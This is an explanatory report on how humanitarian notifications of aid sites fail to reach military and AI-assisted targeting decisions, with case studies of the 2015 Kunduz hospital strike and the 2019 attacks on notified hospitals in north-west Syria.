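# Why humanitarian deconfliction information fails to reach algorithmic targeting systems

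## How notified locations are supposed to reach a strike decision

Humanitarian deconfliction, originally a military term, means sharing the locations and movements of aid workers or protected sites with armed forces so that those forces do not attack them. The channels for doing this are called humanitarian notification systems, and the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) runs many of them. OCHA has defined deconfliction, in a passage quoted by Global Observatory, as an exchange of information meant partly to "avoid potential hazards for humanitarian personnel". Aid agencies have used these systems in places including Afghanistan, Gaza, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Armed forces also keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other places that they may not attack unless those places lose their legal protection. Some forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to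 find and rank possible targets.

A notification can protect people from a strike only if five things happen. An aid agency has to send it, the military has to record it in a database, staff or software have to match the record to a proposed target, the match has to reach the people who decide on or carry out the strike, and those people have to act on it.

### What aid agencies send, and to whom

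The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), an aid agency, describes a three-step procedure in *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)* (2024). An organisation gives the UN, usually OCHA, the GPS coordinates and a description of a site or movement. OCHA passes these to an agreed contact point in each participating warring party. Ideally, the party then acknowledges receipt. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the message is usually a set of coordinates sent by email or through a shared platform.

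The International Committee of the Red Cross and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) deal directly with the warring parties instead of using the UN systems. MSF notifies every party present, including armed groups, and also marks its buildings, since a group without aircraft has little use for coordinates. OCHA has mostly notified states, because states fly the air campaigns. An air force with few people on the ground is also the least likely to know what a given building is.

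Notifications of fixed sites (offices, warehouses, guest houses, hospitals, water plants) are permanent, meaning they stand until someone withdraws them. Notifications of convoys, staff trips and short-lived distribution points are temporary, and NRC recommends giving 24 hours' notice so that military planners have time to include them. In its guide for aid groups in Iraq and Syria, OCHA dates the channel for fixed sites to September 2014 and says the US-led coalition became able to accept movement data later.

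Even fixed sites can take a while to get through. Under OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines* for Yemen, agencies could ask to add or remove a site from Sunday to Wednesday, and OCHA sent the requests to the Saudi-led coalition's contact cell on Thursday. An agency that opened a clinic on a Thursday would have waited a week before the coalition heard of it. (Despite the title, this was an index of notified sites that the UN managed. NRC advises against calling such an index a no-strike list, because the name suggests that anything missing from it is fair game.)

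The range of locations that should be notified is disputed. In Gaza, the UN long limited the system to places that a humanitarian partner ran and believed to be used only for humanitarian purposes. In Syria, the system also covered displacement camps, bakeries and government schools with UN support. In Yemen, the list grew to more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories, and the UN sometimes sent temporary notifications for restaurants and supermarkets that its staff visited. Chatham House argues for a narrow list because no military can meaningfully process tens of thousands of entries and aid agencies cannot vouch for buildings they do not control. The second reason seems stronger, since a database can easily hold 28,000 entries, but someone still has to know whether each location is described correctly.

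Lists also tend to grow, because senior UN staff do not want to be held responsible for a strike on a site they removed, and agencies fear that removing a site exposes it. If fighters take over a notified warehouse, leaving it on the list makes the agency look careless or complicit, but removing it gives the other side useful information about its enemy. One workaround is to clean up the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons for individual removals.

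It is harder to see what the receiving side does with a notification. Some states have refused direct contact with their armed forces and accepted notifications only through diplomats, which adds a step. An acknowledgement, if one comes, shows that the message reached a contact point, but not that anyone entered the location in a targeting database. Warring parties have often treated acknowledgement as permission to operate, although it is not supposed to be.

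### No-strike lists and restricted target lists

One documented example of what should happen next is the US procedure, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set out in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The instruction, which they have since replaced, distinguishes between two lists that outsiders often confuse.

The no-strike list holds places that are civilian by function, such as medical facilities, schools, refugee camps, religious sites, embassies and the property of aid organisations. Some are listed because the law protects them and others because hitting them would damage relations with allies or the local population, so a strike on a listed place does not automatically violate the law. The restricted target list holds valid military targets that forces may attack only under stated limits, for instance with certain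 weapons or only with a named commander's approval. A power station that serves both an army headquarters and a city might belong on the restricted list, but a working hospital does not, because listing it there would already treat it as a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to keep the two lists separate and to compare them, along with the main target list, whenever one of them changes.

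Each regional command has to build and distribute a no-strike list for its area. The entries are kept in the authoritative target database, the official store of facility records, which in 2015 was the Modernized Integrated Database. Aid agencies have no access to it, so under the instruction commands should expect information by fax, phone, email or personal visit, and a coordinator has to enter it. A good nomination to the list includes more than agencies usually send. It gives an outline of the building, the accuracy of the coordinates, the number of people inside and their working hours, and the location must be as precise as it would be for a target. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency then look for typical errors, such as coordinates that point to the centre of a city, or two identification numbers for one building. If an unverified site is at risk, the command may list it first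 and verify it afterwards.

Every record also carries a five-digit code for the building's function. Staff begin a no-strike list by searching the database for a core set of these codes, which covers hospitals, schools, refugee camps and non-governmental organisations. Food storage has a different code, outside the core set and in the less sensitive of two categories. If an analyst reasonably enters an aid agency's warehouse as food storage, the basic search will not find it unless the command has added that code.

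The system handles convoys poorly because it is designed for fixed places, and a convoy may be on a particular road for only a couple of hours. The guidelines for automatically generating the list apply to entries with fixed geographic coordinates, and the two categories of sensitivity apply only to facilities. Staff can add other entries by hand.

When a commander decides that a protected building has lost its protection, staff add a "hostile" code to its record beside the original one and move the building from the no-strike list to a target list. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may authorise this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow forces to skip the paperwork when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait, or when troops are taking fire from the site.

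### From a possible target to a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US targeting doctrine, divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to damage assessment. Most planned strikes go through deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare the target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or change during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and staff fit the same checks into the time available.

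Target development is the work of identifying a possible target, describing it and fixing its coordinates. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025), by a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, divides this work into three stages. In the basic stage, analysts locate the object, describe it and enter it in a database. In the intermediate stage, they add what a commander needs to judge it: its significance, its critical parts, the expected effect of destroying it and the sources. The advanced stage covers the choice of weapon, the exact aimpoint and the estimate of civilian harm.

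Two reviews fall between the intermediate and advanced stages. In target vetting, other parts of the intelligence community check that the information behind the target is accurate. In target validation, staff check that striking it would be lawful, comply with the rules of engagement and serve the commander's aims. Vetting is the natural time to notice that a "warehouse" is a clinic, but Voss points out that it is optional in US practice. Validation is required, but a lawyer will approve the target if the legal analysis is sound, even when the file it relies on is wrong.

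The next step is collateral damage estimation, a calculation of the harm to people and objects near the target. An analyst measures a hazard radius for the chosen weapon and looks for protected or civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are some, the analyst moves up to the next of five levels, with tighter limits on the weapon and how to use it. In the first three levels, the threshold is a risk of serious wounds below 10 percent for an unprotected person standing in the open. The fourth uses structural damage to nearby buildings, and at the fifth the analyst estimates civilian casualties. If that number exceeds the cutoff in the rules of engagement, the decision goes to a higher authority, in some cases the defence secretary or the president.

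Several limits of this method bear directly on aid workers:

- The imagery behind the estimate may be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. A clinic that opened ten weeks ago can be absent from a picture that satisfies the rule.
- The method leaves out "unknown transient" civilians, such as cars passing on a road. A notification is one of the few things that could turn an aid convoy from unknown to known.
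- Commanders need no estimate for direct-fire guns of up to 105 mm on aircraft, although the legal duties still apply.
- The estimate concerns what is near the target. If analysts have mistaken the hospital itself for a headquarters, the calculation starts from the wrong building. As Voss notes, a civilian building that analysts wrongly count as part of a military compound drops out of the estimate altogether.

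The last checks come at execution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. They also make everyone involved, including weapons operators, responsible for locating the target accurately and looking for protected sites around it. In a dynamic strike, the crew and its controllers find the object, fix its position, track it, decide, engage and assess. For a planned target, they confirm that earlier decisions still hold. Battle management software can show the no-strike list as a layer on the map. Units without a connection to the database depend on web postings, email or message traffic, and a crew with neither the map layer nor any of these must rely on what it can see.

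Crews and analysts have to interpret what they see. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul mistook an aid worker's car for a suicide bomber's and killed ten civilians, including the aid worker and seven children. The strike team had told the approving officer that it was "beyond reasonably certain" of the match. Voss cites the Air Force inspector general's finding that confirmation bias contributed to the error, because people who expected a bomber interpreted ordinary movements as a bomber's. A list of protected buildings does little to prevent that kind of mistake.

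### Where AI comes in

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to find, rank or describe possible targets for people who decide whether to strike. It might compare satellite images, combine intercepted signals with drone video, or propose a list of buildings in order of priority. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The same recognition software could serve in both, and a person who approves a machine's suggestions in a few seconds each may contribute little to the decision. But the distinction matters for notifications because decision support still involves people, whom a warning may or may not reach.

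Such systems are used mostly in target development, so they first affect the third link, the matching of records to targets. Software can in principle compare every proposed coordinate with every no-strike entry in moments, as the US Maven Smart System's check is meant to do, but each comparison is only as reliable as the two records in it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a 2026 legal analysis, warns that a tool fed with old facility codes could pass an old error into a strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Software that proposes targets faster also leaves people less time for each one, unless the checks speed up at the same rate.

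### What the law requires

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or specially protected one. The United States never joined the treaty but, as Voss records, accepts a duty under customary law to take feasible precautions to verify targets. What is "feasible" depends on the time, means and circumstances. Just Security reads the word as requiring at least reasonably current data. If there is doubt about whether a place such as a school is in military use, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume it is civilian.

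Hospitals and other medical units also have special protection. They lose it only if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and the attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Relief workers are civilians, so they may be attacked only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 71 of the Protocol separately obliges the parties to respect and protect relief personnel.

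None of these rules mentions notification, and a site's legal protection does not depend on it. Warring parties have argued otherwise. After the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, coalition officials sought to justify the attack by saying that nobody had notified them of the site, an argument that Chatham House treats as an abuse of the system. A notified building can still become a lawful target if fighters use it to store arms, and a notified site next to a lawful target may be damaged without any breach of the law. But notification changes what the attacker knows. It is hard for a military to argue that verification was not feasible when it had received the coordinates a month earlier, and investigators are likely to take that into account.

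### The five links and their arithmetic

With the procedure in view, it is possible to say more exactly what counts as failure at each link.

1. **Sent.** The agency sends a correct, current location or movement, in time, to the party that might strike. Failure includes silence, wrong coordinates, a site the agency has left but never withdrawn, and a message to one warring party when another does the bombing.
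2. **Recorded.** Military staff enter the location in the database that targeting staff use, in the right place and under the right function, and keep it up to date. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because, as Voss recounts, none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location.
3. **Matched.** When someone proposes a target, staff or software compare it with the record and recognise the same place, or one within the weapon's reach. The link fails if nobody runs the comparison, if the two sets of coordinates differ too much, or if the target is a person or vehicle with no address to compare.
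4. **Delivered.** The match reaches the commander who approves the strike and the crew that carries it out, before the weapon leaves. A warning that stays at headquarters fails here.
5. **Acted on.** Those people hold fire, change the plan, or establish that the site has lost its protection and give any warning the law requires. The link fails if they have the information and strike anyway, whether from disbelief, misjudgement or intent.

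Suppose, with invented numbers, that each link works 95 percent of the time and that the links are independent of one another. Of 1,000 notifications, 950 get past the first link, about 903 past the second, 857 past the third and 815 past the fourth. About 774 take effect:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Together, five fairly reliable steps lose about 23 percent of the notifications. For 95 percent to get through, each step would have to work about 99 percent of the time. Repairing one step has limited value if another is weak. If one step works half the time, half of the notifications fail even when the other four steps are perfect. The 23 percent is the share of notified sites whose notification would be useless if they came near a target list. Most never do, so the figure does not show how many sites forces will hit.

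The links probably don't fail independently. A wrong coordinate at the first link also makes the record, the match and the crew's map wrong. Officers learn to discount a long, unreliable list, so careless notification makes them less likely to act on it later. If each of five links fails for 5 percent of notifications, the share that take effect could be anywhere from 75 percent, if no notification fails at more than one link, to 95 percent, if the same notifications fail at every link.

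That range reflects averages over a whole war, which don't show how the chain performs in the worst weeks. During heavy fighting, vetting gets shorter, databases fall behind and messages get lost, all at the same time. If each link worked 99 percent of the time in quiet periods and 80 percent during an offensive, the chain would deliver 95 percent of notifications in quiet periods and 33 percent during the offensive, when most of the bombs fall. Chatham House reports that contact with armed groups has broken down during particularly intense hostilities, when notifications could matter most.

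The arithmetic fits the fifth link least well, because that link depends on good faith. A failure rate describes how often a force that means to respect notifications fails by accident. It doesn't apply in the same sense to a force that means to ignore them or use them to choose targets, and better data at the first four links would only give that force a more accurate list.

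## Kunduz, 2015: a hospital on the no-strike list

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on MSF's trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military had the hospital's coordinates and had put it on the no-strike list about a year earlier. AI played no part in the attack. Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from the military's own investigation, which US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the region, released in April 2016 with heavy redactions.

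### From MSF's e-mail to the gunship

Taliban fighters took most of Kunduz on 28 September. The next day, according to MSF's internal review (2015), staff again e-mailed the hospital's GPS coordinates to the US Department of Defense, the US army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries. Both US recipients confirmed receipt and said they had passed the coordinates on. MSF had taken the GPS reading directly in front of the main building.

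The coordinates were correct, and the military had entered them properly in its no-strike database, as CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms. *Killing over Kunduz* (2016), the Geographical Imaginations blog's close reading of the investigation report, dates the listing to October 2014. General John Campbell, the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, said in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that his headquarters received MSF's September message and distributed it to subordinate headquarters.

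Geographical Imaginations reports that the staff who planned the operation in Kunduz vetted and approved two plans for sending special forces into the city without consulting the no-strike list. A member of the Special Operations Task Force, the headquarters at Bagram airfield that oversaw those teams, testified that the task force had no access to the list. Its staff learned of the hospital by chance on the night of 29 September, when someone was looking for places that could treat wounded American soldiers. They then added it to their own database and e-mailed its location to the surveillance units covering Kunduz. The soldiers in the city started out with a single 1:50,000 map, on which the 400 metres between the hospital and the building they later meant to hit would measure 8 millimetres.

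The gunship was an AC-130, a converted transport plane that circles its target and fires from the side. On the evening of 2 October it took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, and in the rush the crew left without the normal briefing or the no-strike data. The troops turned out not to need help, so the plane went to Kunduz instead. At 18:47 an officer at Bagram e-mailed the crew a package that included the hospital's location, but it never arrived because one of the aircraft's communication systems had failed on the way. The officer received no acknowledgement but did not read out the location over the radio, which still worked.

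### What the crew heard and saw

Afghan special forces believed the Taliban were holding a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence agency, and planned to clear it. The US ground commander could see neither that building nor the hospital. He gave the crew the correct coordinates for the NDS building through his air controller. But the crew, believing someone had fired a missile at them, had moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where the aircraft's sensors were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, their sights pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the target.

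They then looked for a building that fitted the description. *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (Cox 2020), by a former US Army lawyer, traces the description to Afghan soldiers, who gave it by telephone and through an interpreter. As the ground commander remembered it, the description was of a long T-shaped building in a walled compound, with an arched gate facing north. The hospital was the nearest large building to the field, and it roughly matched.

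An article in the *New York Times Magazine* suggested that Afghan forces might have described the hospital on purpose, as the legal summary *U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation* (2016) notes. Cox considers this very unlikely, partly because the Afghans' directions for their second objective pointed north, away from the hospital.

Once the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, its targeting system pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the description over the coordinates. They watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw no weapons or hostile activity. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof the day before, but the building had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night.

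The controller told the crew that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine people visible there were "hostile". Cox mainly blames that word. The ground commander wanted the crew to fire only to defend an Afghan convoy, but the crew understood "hostile" to mean that they could attack the people below whatever they were doing. The investigators judged the commander more harshly than Cox does, finding that he had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement because he could not reasonably have believed that the convoy was under attack (quoted in Margulies, 2016, *Centcom Report on the Kunduz Hospital Attack*). Cox calls the official findings legally deficient, but he is not a detached critic, since he discussed the case at length with friends who had advised the commands involved.

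One minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram that they were about to engage and gave the hospital's coordinates as their target. According to Campbell, the headquarters had those coordinates and access to the no-strike list, but nobody realised that the coordinates were on it. (This seems to conflict with the task force member's testimony about access, though by then the hospital was also in the task force's own database.) Campbell blamed the loss of video and e-mail from the aircraft, and a belief at headquarters that the troops needed immediate protection. He said another contributing failure was that US forces had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

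The strike also did not need approval from headquarters. Cox explains that the ground commander could authorise it because the controller had presented it as self-defence.

### The calls during the attack

MSF staff in Kabul and New York started calling within minutes.

| Local time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2:08 | The gunship opens fire. | Campbell |
| 2:19 | MSF in Kabul telephones Resolute Support, the NATO mission. The person who takes MSF's call asks the operations centre about an airstrike, but nobody there realises that the gunship is hitting the hospital. | MSF; Cox |
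| About 2:20 | Task force staff ask for the coordinates of the target under attack. | Margulies |
| About 2:22 | US personnel ask the crew to confirm that the MSF site is unharmed. The crew reply that it is untouched. | Margulies |
| 2:32 | MSF calls OCHA's military liaison and a Department of Defense contact in Washington. | MSF |
| 2:33 | The person who took MSF's call enters the operations centre and says, "You're hitting the Trauma Center". | Cox |
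| 2:37 | The gunship fires its last round. | Cox |
| 2:38 | The task force calls a ceasefire. | Cox |
| 2:52 | Resolute Support texts MSF that it still does not know what happened. | MSF |
| 2:56 | MSF texts Resolute Support, insisting that the airstrikes stop. | MSF |
| 3:13 | MSF tells OCHA's liaison that the firing has stopped. | MSF |

The exchange at 2:22 was probably the best chance to cut the attack short. But the crew had no coordinates for the hospital, so they could not reliably tell whether they were hitting it. They answered that they had damaged only the T-shaped building and structures next to it. If someone at Bagram had compared the target's coordinates with the hospital's, it would not have mattered what the crew believed they were hitting.

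The operations centre had the right information by 2:33, but the gunship kept firing for four more minutes. An officer whom Cox takes to be the chief of operations recalled that the first reaction was "to do nothing about the strike". The officer did not know the situation on the ground and gave commanders the benefit of the doubt when they said they were acting in self-defence.

CENTCOM says the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38, but according to Campbell, the gunship had already stopped firing by the time the commander and headquarters understood the mistake. If Campbell is right, MSF's calls did not shorten the attack, although the first came 18 minutes before the last round.

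MSF disputes the length of the attack. Its staff estimated that the firing lasted about an hour, and some said an hour and a quarter. The investigators, who had the aircraft's video, radio transcripts and message logs, put it at 30 minutes and 8 seconds. Those records are better evidence of when the gunship fired than the memories of people sheltering in a burning compound. But MSF's text messages from 2:56 onwards show that its offices believed at the time that the strikes were continuing, and Cox, who has studied the report closely, has no adequate explanation for the difference.

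### Findings, discipline and MSF's objection

The investigators attributed the attack to human error, compounded by equipment and process failures. They also cited the fatigue of the special forces, who had been fighting for nearly five days. They found that neither the crew nor the ground force knew the target was a hospital, but that those who requested the strike and those who carried it out had not taken appropriate steps to verify the target. They also faulted the response to MSF's calls.

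CENTCOM (2016) reported that the investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Commanders removed one officer from command, issued reprimands, and ordered formal counselling and retraining, but nobody faced a court-martial. CENTCOM accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but said this was not a war crime because the errors were unintentional.

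Margulies agrees with the outcome but not the reasoning. A war crime does not always require intent, and recklessness may be enough. In his view, a prosecutor would have had difficulty because US forces as a whole may have had all the information they needed, while no single person had enough of it to be aware of the risk. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, use the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties to argue that many errors that harm civilians are the predictable result of faulty systems. They argue that enforcing states' duty to correct those systems would prevent more of these errors than prosecuting individuals would.

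MSF objected that the military was investigating itself, and on 7 October 2015 called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission was willing, but a month later the US and Afghan governments had still not consented. A US military spokesman called the American report "complete" and dismissed questions about an independent investigation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. MSF acknowledged in *One year after Kunduz* that it had received more from the United States than from any other military that had bombed its facilities. *An environment conducive to mistakes* (Bouchet-Saulnier and Whittall, 2019) points out that neither the Afghan government nor NATO published its full investigation.

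The three generals who led the US investigation came from outside Afghanistan, and they reported failures in the planning and approval of operations in Kunduz. But Campbell ordered the investigation, approved its report and decided the discipline for 12 of the 16, and his headquarters had handled MSF's coordinates. On 30 September he had also stressed to the ground commander, by video link, how important it was to retake the city, and the commander then told his men that this was "a no fail mission". Campbell was poorly placed to judge whether that pressure contributed to the attack, and the redactions make it hard for anyone else to judge.

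### What a coordinate check would have caught

Of the five links, MSF was responsible for sending the location, and it clearly did so. Recording also worked, since the location was in the central database, although some of the staff who needed the record apparently could not open it. Matching failed when planners did not consult the list, and again when headquarters received the hospital's coordinates from the crew and did not check them against it. Delivery failed because the aircraft left without the list and nobody followed up the lost e-mail. The last link, acting on a warning, could not work before the firing began because neither the crew nor the ground commander had received one. It failed at 2:33, when the operations centre had a warning but hesitated.

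An automatic check, like the one the Maven Smart System is now meant to perform, would very probably have caught the failure at headquarters. The software would only have had to compare the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list and raise an alarm if any entry lay within, say, 100 metres. That margin would have covered both points that MSF had sent, one for the main building and one for its offices, which are about 40 metres apart. A computer could easily have run the check in a minute, which is very little time for an officer to search a list by hand during a battle.

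The same check on the ground commander's request would have found nothing, because the coordinates for the NDS building were correct and the hospital was some 400 metres away. Widening the alarm radius to 500 metres would have flagged the hospital, but it would also have covered 25 times the area and, in a city, set off far more alarms. So the check has to use the coordinates of the building the crew is aiming at, and it has to run before every strike, including self-defence strikes that need no higher approval. Comparing the crew's target with the one the ground force had requested would also have helped, even without the no-strike list, because the two were about 400 metres apart.

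Even if an alarm had flagged the match, an officer might have concluded that the hospital had lost its protection. On 1 October a US official had asked MSF whether Taliban fighters were "holed up" in the hospital, and two days later the controller told the crew that the Taliban controlled the compound. But the officer would at least have had to ask what evidence there was, and whether anyone had given MSF the warning that the law requires.

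After the attack, Campbell ordered extra training for more than 9,000 personnel, a review of targeting and stricter use of the no-strike list, and the command gave MSF direct contact details for its operations centre. A wider US policy on civilian harm came later. The most direct fix was to load the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews depend less on messages sent during the flight. At Kunduz, even an 11-month-old copy would have included the hospital, though not a clinic that had opened the previous week. A crew that loses its data link in flight can learn of a new site only if someone reads out the location over the radio.

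## Syria, 2014 to 2020: the UN list given to the warring parties

In Kunduz, MSF had sent its coordinates directly to the military that later fired on its hospital. In Syria, aid agencies could send theirs to OCHA, which forwarded them to several foreign militaries but not to the Syrian government, whose aircraft were bombing rebel-held areas. When air strikes hit hospitals on OCHA's list in the north-west in 2019, outsiders could not easily tell whether the attackers had received the coordinates. Some aid workers feared that the attackers were using the list to choose targets.

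### How the mechanism worked

OCHA set up the mechanism in 2014 at the request of the aid agencies' coordinating group in Damascus. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* excerpts a summary in which a later UN inquiry described the mechanism in detail. OCHA sent locations to contact points in the US-led coalition, Russia and Turkey, and again to Russia and the United States as chairs of a diplomatic group on Syria. It expected Russia to inform the Syrian government, and it sent nothing to the armed opposition groups.

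Participation was voluntary. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, reported in June 2019 that agencies could submit any fixed site that served a humanitarian purpose, and that they had to announce convoys at least 72 hours ahead. In April 2018, twelve organisations running sixty clinics in the rebel-held north-west joined. By late 2018 the list held 778 sites.

OCHA forwarded the coordinates exactly as it received them. The agency that submitted them signed a statement that they were correct, and OCHA did not check. OCHA also gave no detailed instructions for taking the reading, so agencies used different methods. One might have taken it at the gate, and another might have picked the middle of the roof on a satellite image.

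The recipients promised very little. OCHA usually asked them to acknowledge a notification but did not systematically require it, and they did not have to accept that a site was humanitarian. The guidance did not cover what should happen after a strike on a notified site, although OCHA began informing the parties of such strikes and asking them to investigate. For the neighbouring war, OCHA's *Deconfliction of Movements in Iraq* told aid agencies that militaries would not publish the data or use it for any other purpose. This was OCHA's own assurance to the agencies, and the guide also warned that the arrangement did not guarantee anyone's safety.

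### Errors in the list and in who received it

Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, complained in September 2019 that Moscow often received inaccurate information about listed facilities, according to TASS's *Russia’s UN envoy cautions that reports of air strikes against Idlib hospitals*. OCHA did not check coordinates, so some wrong ones probably got through. But the UN inquiry examined the coordinates OCHA had sent for two damaged clinics and a child protection centre, and found all three accurate.

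The inquiry found clearer errors in how notifications were distributed. OCHA had e-mailed those three to Russia but not to the coalition or Turkey. It had told the coalition and Turkey, but not Russia, about a Palestinian refugee camp at Nayrab, near Aleppo. UN News (2020) reported that the UN also asked the inquiry to examine damage to a hospital in As-Suqaylabiyah that turned out not to be on the list. The UN apparently could not easily tell which sites were on its list.

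OCHA tightened the procedure in September 2019. It began plotting each location on a map and sending the map back to the agency, which had to confirm it. OCHA then gave the notification a reference number, sent it to the parties and requested an acknowledgement. An agency could also ask OCHA to notify only certain parties. The map check should catch a clinic placed in the wrong village, but it can't show whether the building is still a clinic, and OCHA had no staff in the north-west who could visit and check.

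### The Board of Inquiry

On 30 July 2019, ten members of the Security Council petitioned the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, over the failure to investigate 14 attacks, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry*. Two days later he announced a Board of Inquiry. Its three members, led by a retired Nigerian general, could not make legal findings. They had to establish the facts, causes and attribution of seven incidents in the north-west and recommend how to prevent more.

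The Syrian government did not respond to requests to visit the sites, so the Board relied on witnesses, aid organisations and satellite images. Its 185-page report is confidential, but Guterres released a summary of 23 pages on 6 April 2020, Courthouse News reported. Leaving aside the As-Suqaylabiyah hospital, Hamza, UN News and BBC News' *Syria War* give these conclusions:

| Date in 2019 | Site | Who the Board thought responsible | Certainty |
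|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Secondary school, Madiq Castle | Syrian government and/or its allies | Highly probable |
| 3 May | Rakaya clinic | Syrian government | Highly probable |
| 7 May | Kafr Nabutha clinic | Syrian government and its allies | Plausible |
| 14 May | Nayrab refugee camp | Armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the jihadist group that dominated Idlib | Probable |
| 4 July | Kafr Nobol Surgical Hospital | Syrian government and/or its allies | Highly probable |
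| 28 July | Ariha child protection centre | Syrian government and/or its allies | Highly probable |

None of these findings is conclusive, and none names Russia. Just Security's *National Security at the United Nations This Week* contrasted that omission with the strong evidence of Russian involvement reported in the *New York Times*.

The Board tested one Syrian defence, the ambassador's written claim in July 2019 that terrorist groups had overrun every health facility in Idlib and that these were no longer civilian objects. It found nothing to support this at the Rakaya clinic, which was treating patients when an explosion 15 metres away put it out of service. Two barrel bombs had fallen on the village two days earlier, one about 100 metres from the clinic. In Ariha a strike landed 50 metres from the child protection centre, and the next day another landed two or three metres from its front.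 The attackers may have been aiming at these buildings and correcting their aim, but bombs scattered over a small town could produce the same pattern.

The Board recommended that OCHA notify all parties directly, including the Syrian government, unless an agency formally objected on security grounds. It also recommended that relevant opposition groups take part, that OCHA consistently request acknowledgements, and that agencies notify particular buildings in a refugee camp instead of the whole camp. At Nayrab, OCHA had notified the entire camp, where a pro-government militia had a strong presence. The Board also suggested the name "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism", because some agencies had thought the scheme replaced the law.

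Guterres was unsure which parties should receive the information. He appointed a three-person panel under Jan Egeland to advise him and report by May 2021, according to the United Nations' *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021).

### The hospital strikes of 5 May 2019

The Board examined the July strike on the hospital in Kafr Nobol (also spelled Kafr Nabl) but not an earlier attack on 5 May, for which the public evidence against Russia is much stronger. That day, air strikes hit three notified hospitals, in Kafr Nobol, Hass and Kafr Zita, according to a list that the Syrian American Medical Society (SAMS), an aid organisation, gave The Century Foundation.

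The strikes on Kafr Nobol killed two people. Physicians for Human Rights' *Landmark Filing at UN Human Rights Committee Accuses Russia of Hospital Bombing* describes intercepted audio in which Russian pilots confirm releasing their weapons at the moment video shows the hospital being hit. Observers also reported Russian aircraft in the area. The front line was about 20 kilometres away. Open Society Foundations' *An Unprecedented Chance to Confront Russian Attacks on Hospitals in Syria* confirms that the hospital was on the list Russia had received from the UN.

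In 2024 a cousin of the two dead, together with the charity that supported the hospital, took this evidence to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. Both organisations support the complaint, so these accounts come from one side, but recordings that match a video to the minute are harder to dismiss than a witness's memory.

Human Rights Watch's *Targeting Life in Idlib* (2020) studied 46 air and ground attacks by Syria and Russia, which damaged 12 health facilities. It found no sign of opposition fighters or weapons near any of them, and no resident recalled a warning. It attributed one hospital strike on the afternoon of 5 May to Russia because flight spotters had seen a Russian aircraft in the area minutes before.

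### Did the information fail to arrive, or did the attackers ignore it?

The notification about the Nayrab camp almost certainly never reached those who fired on it. The Board concluded that opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably fired the projectiles, which killed 11 people. It found no sign that anyone had told the armed opposition about the camp. The UN buildings inside were marked, but markings offer little protection against inaccurate weapons fired from a distance.

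Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha are harder to classify. Russia had accurate coordinates for each site months before it was attacked. The Board suspected that Syrian forces, perhaps with allies, were responsible, but could not establish whether Russia had passed the coordinates on. If Russia had not, the Syrian pilots may never have been notified. If it had, the failure was at the fifth link, acting on the warning.

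Although Moscow received the list, any Russian crew that hit a listed hospital may not have known it was there. The US military had the Kunduz hospital on its no-strike list, but the crew that attacked it took off without the list. The United States admitted that mistake and explained how its staff had lost the information, whereas Russia denied the strikes. As UN officials kept reporting attacks on notified hospitals to the Security Council, it became much harder to believe that the information had simply been lost. In June 2019 the head of OCHA, Mark Lowcock, told the UN Security Council's *8561st meeting* (2019) that he had written to Russia to ask how it used the information.

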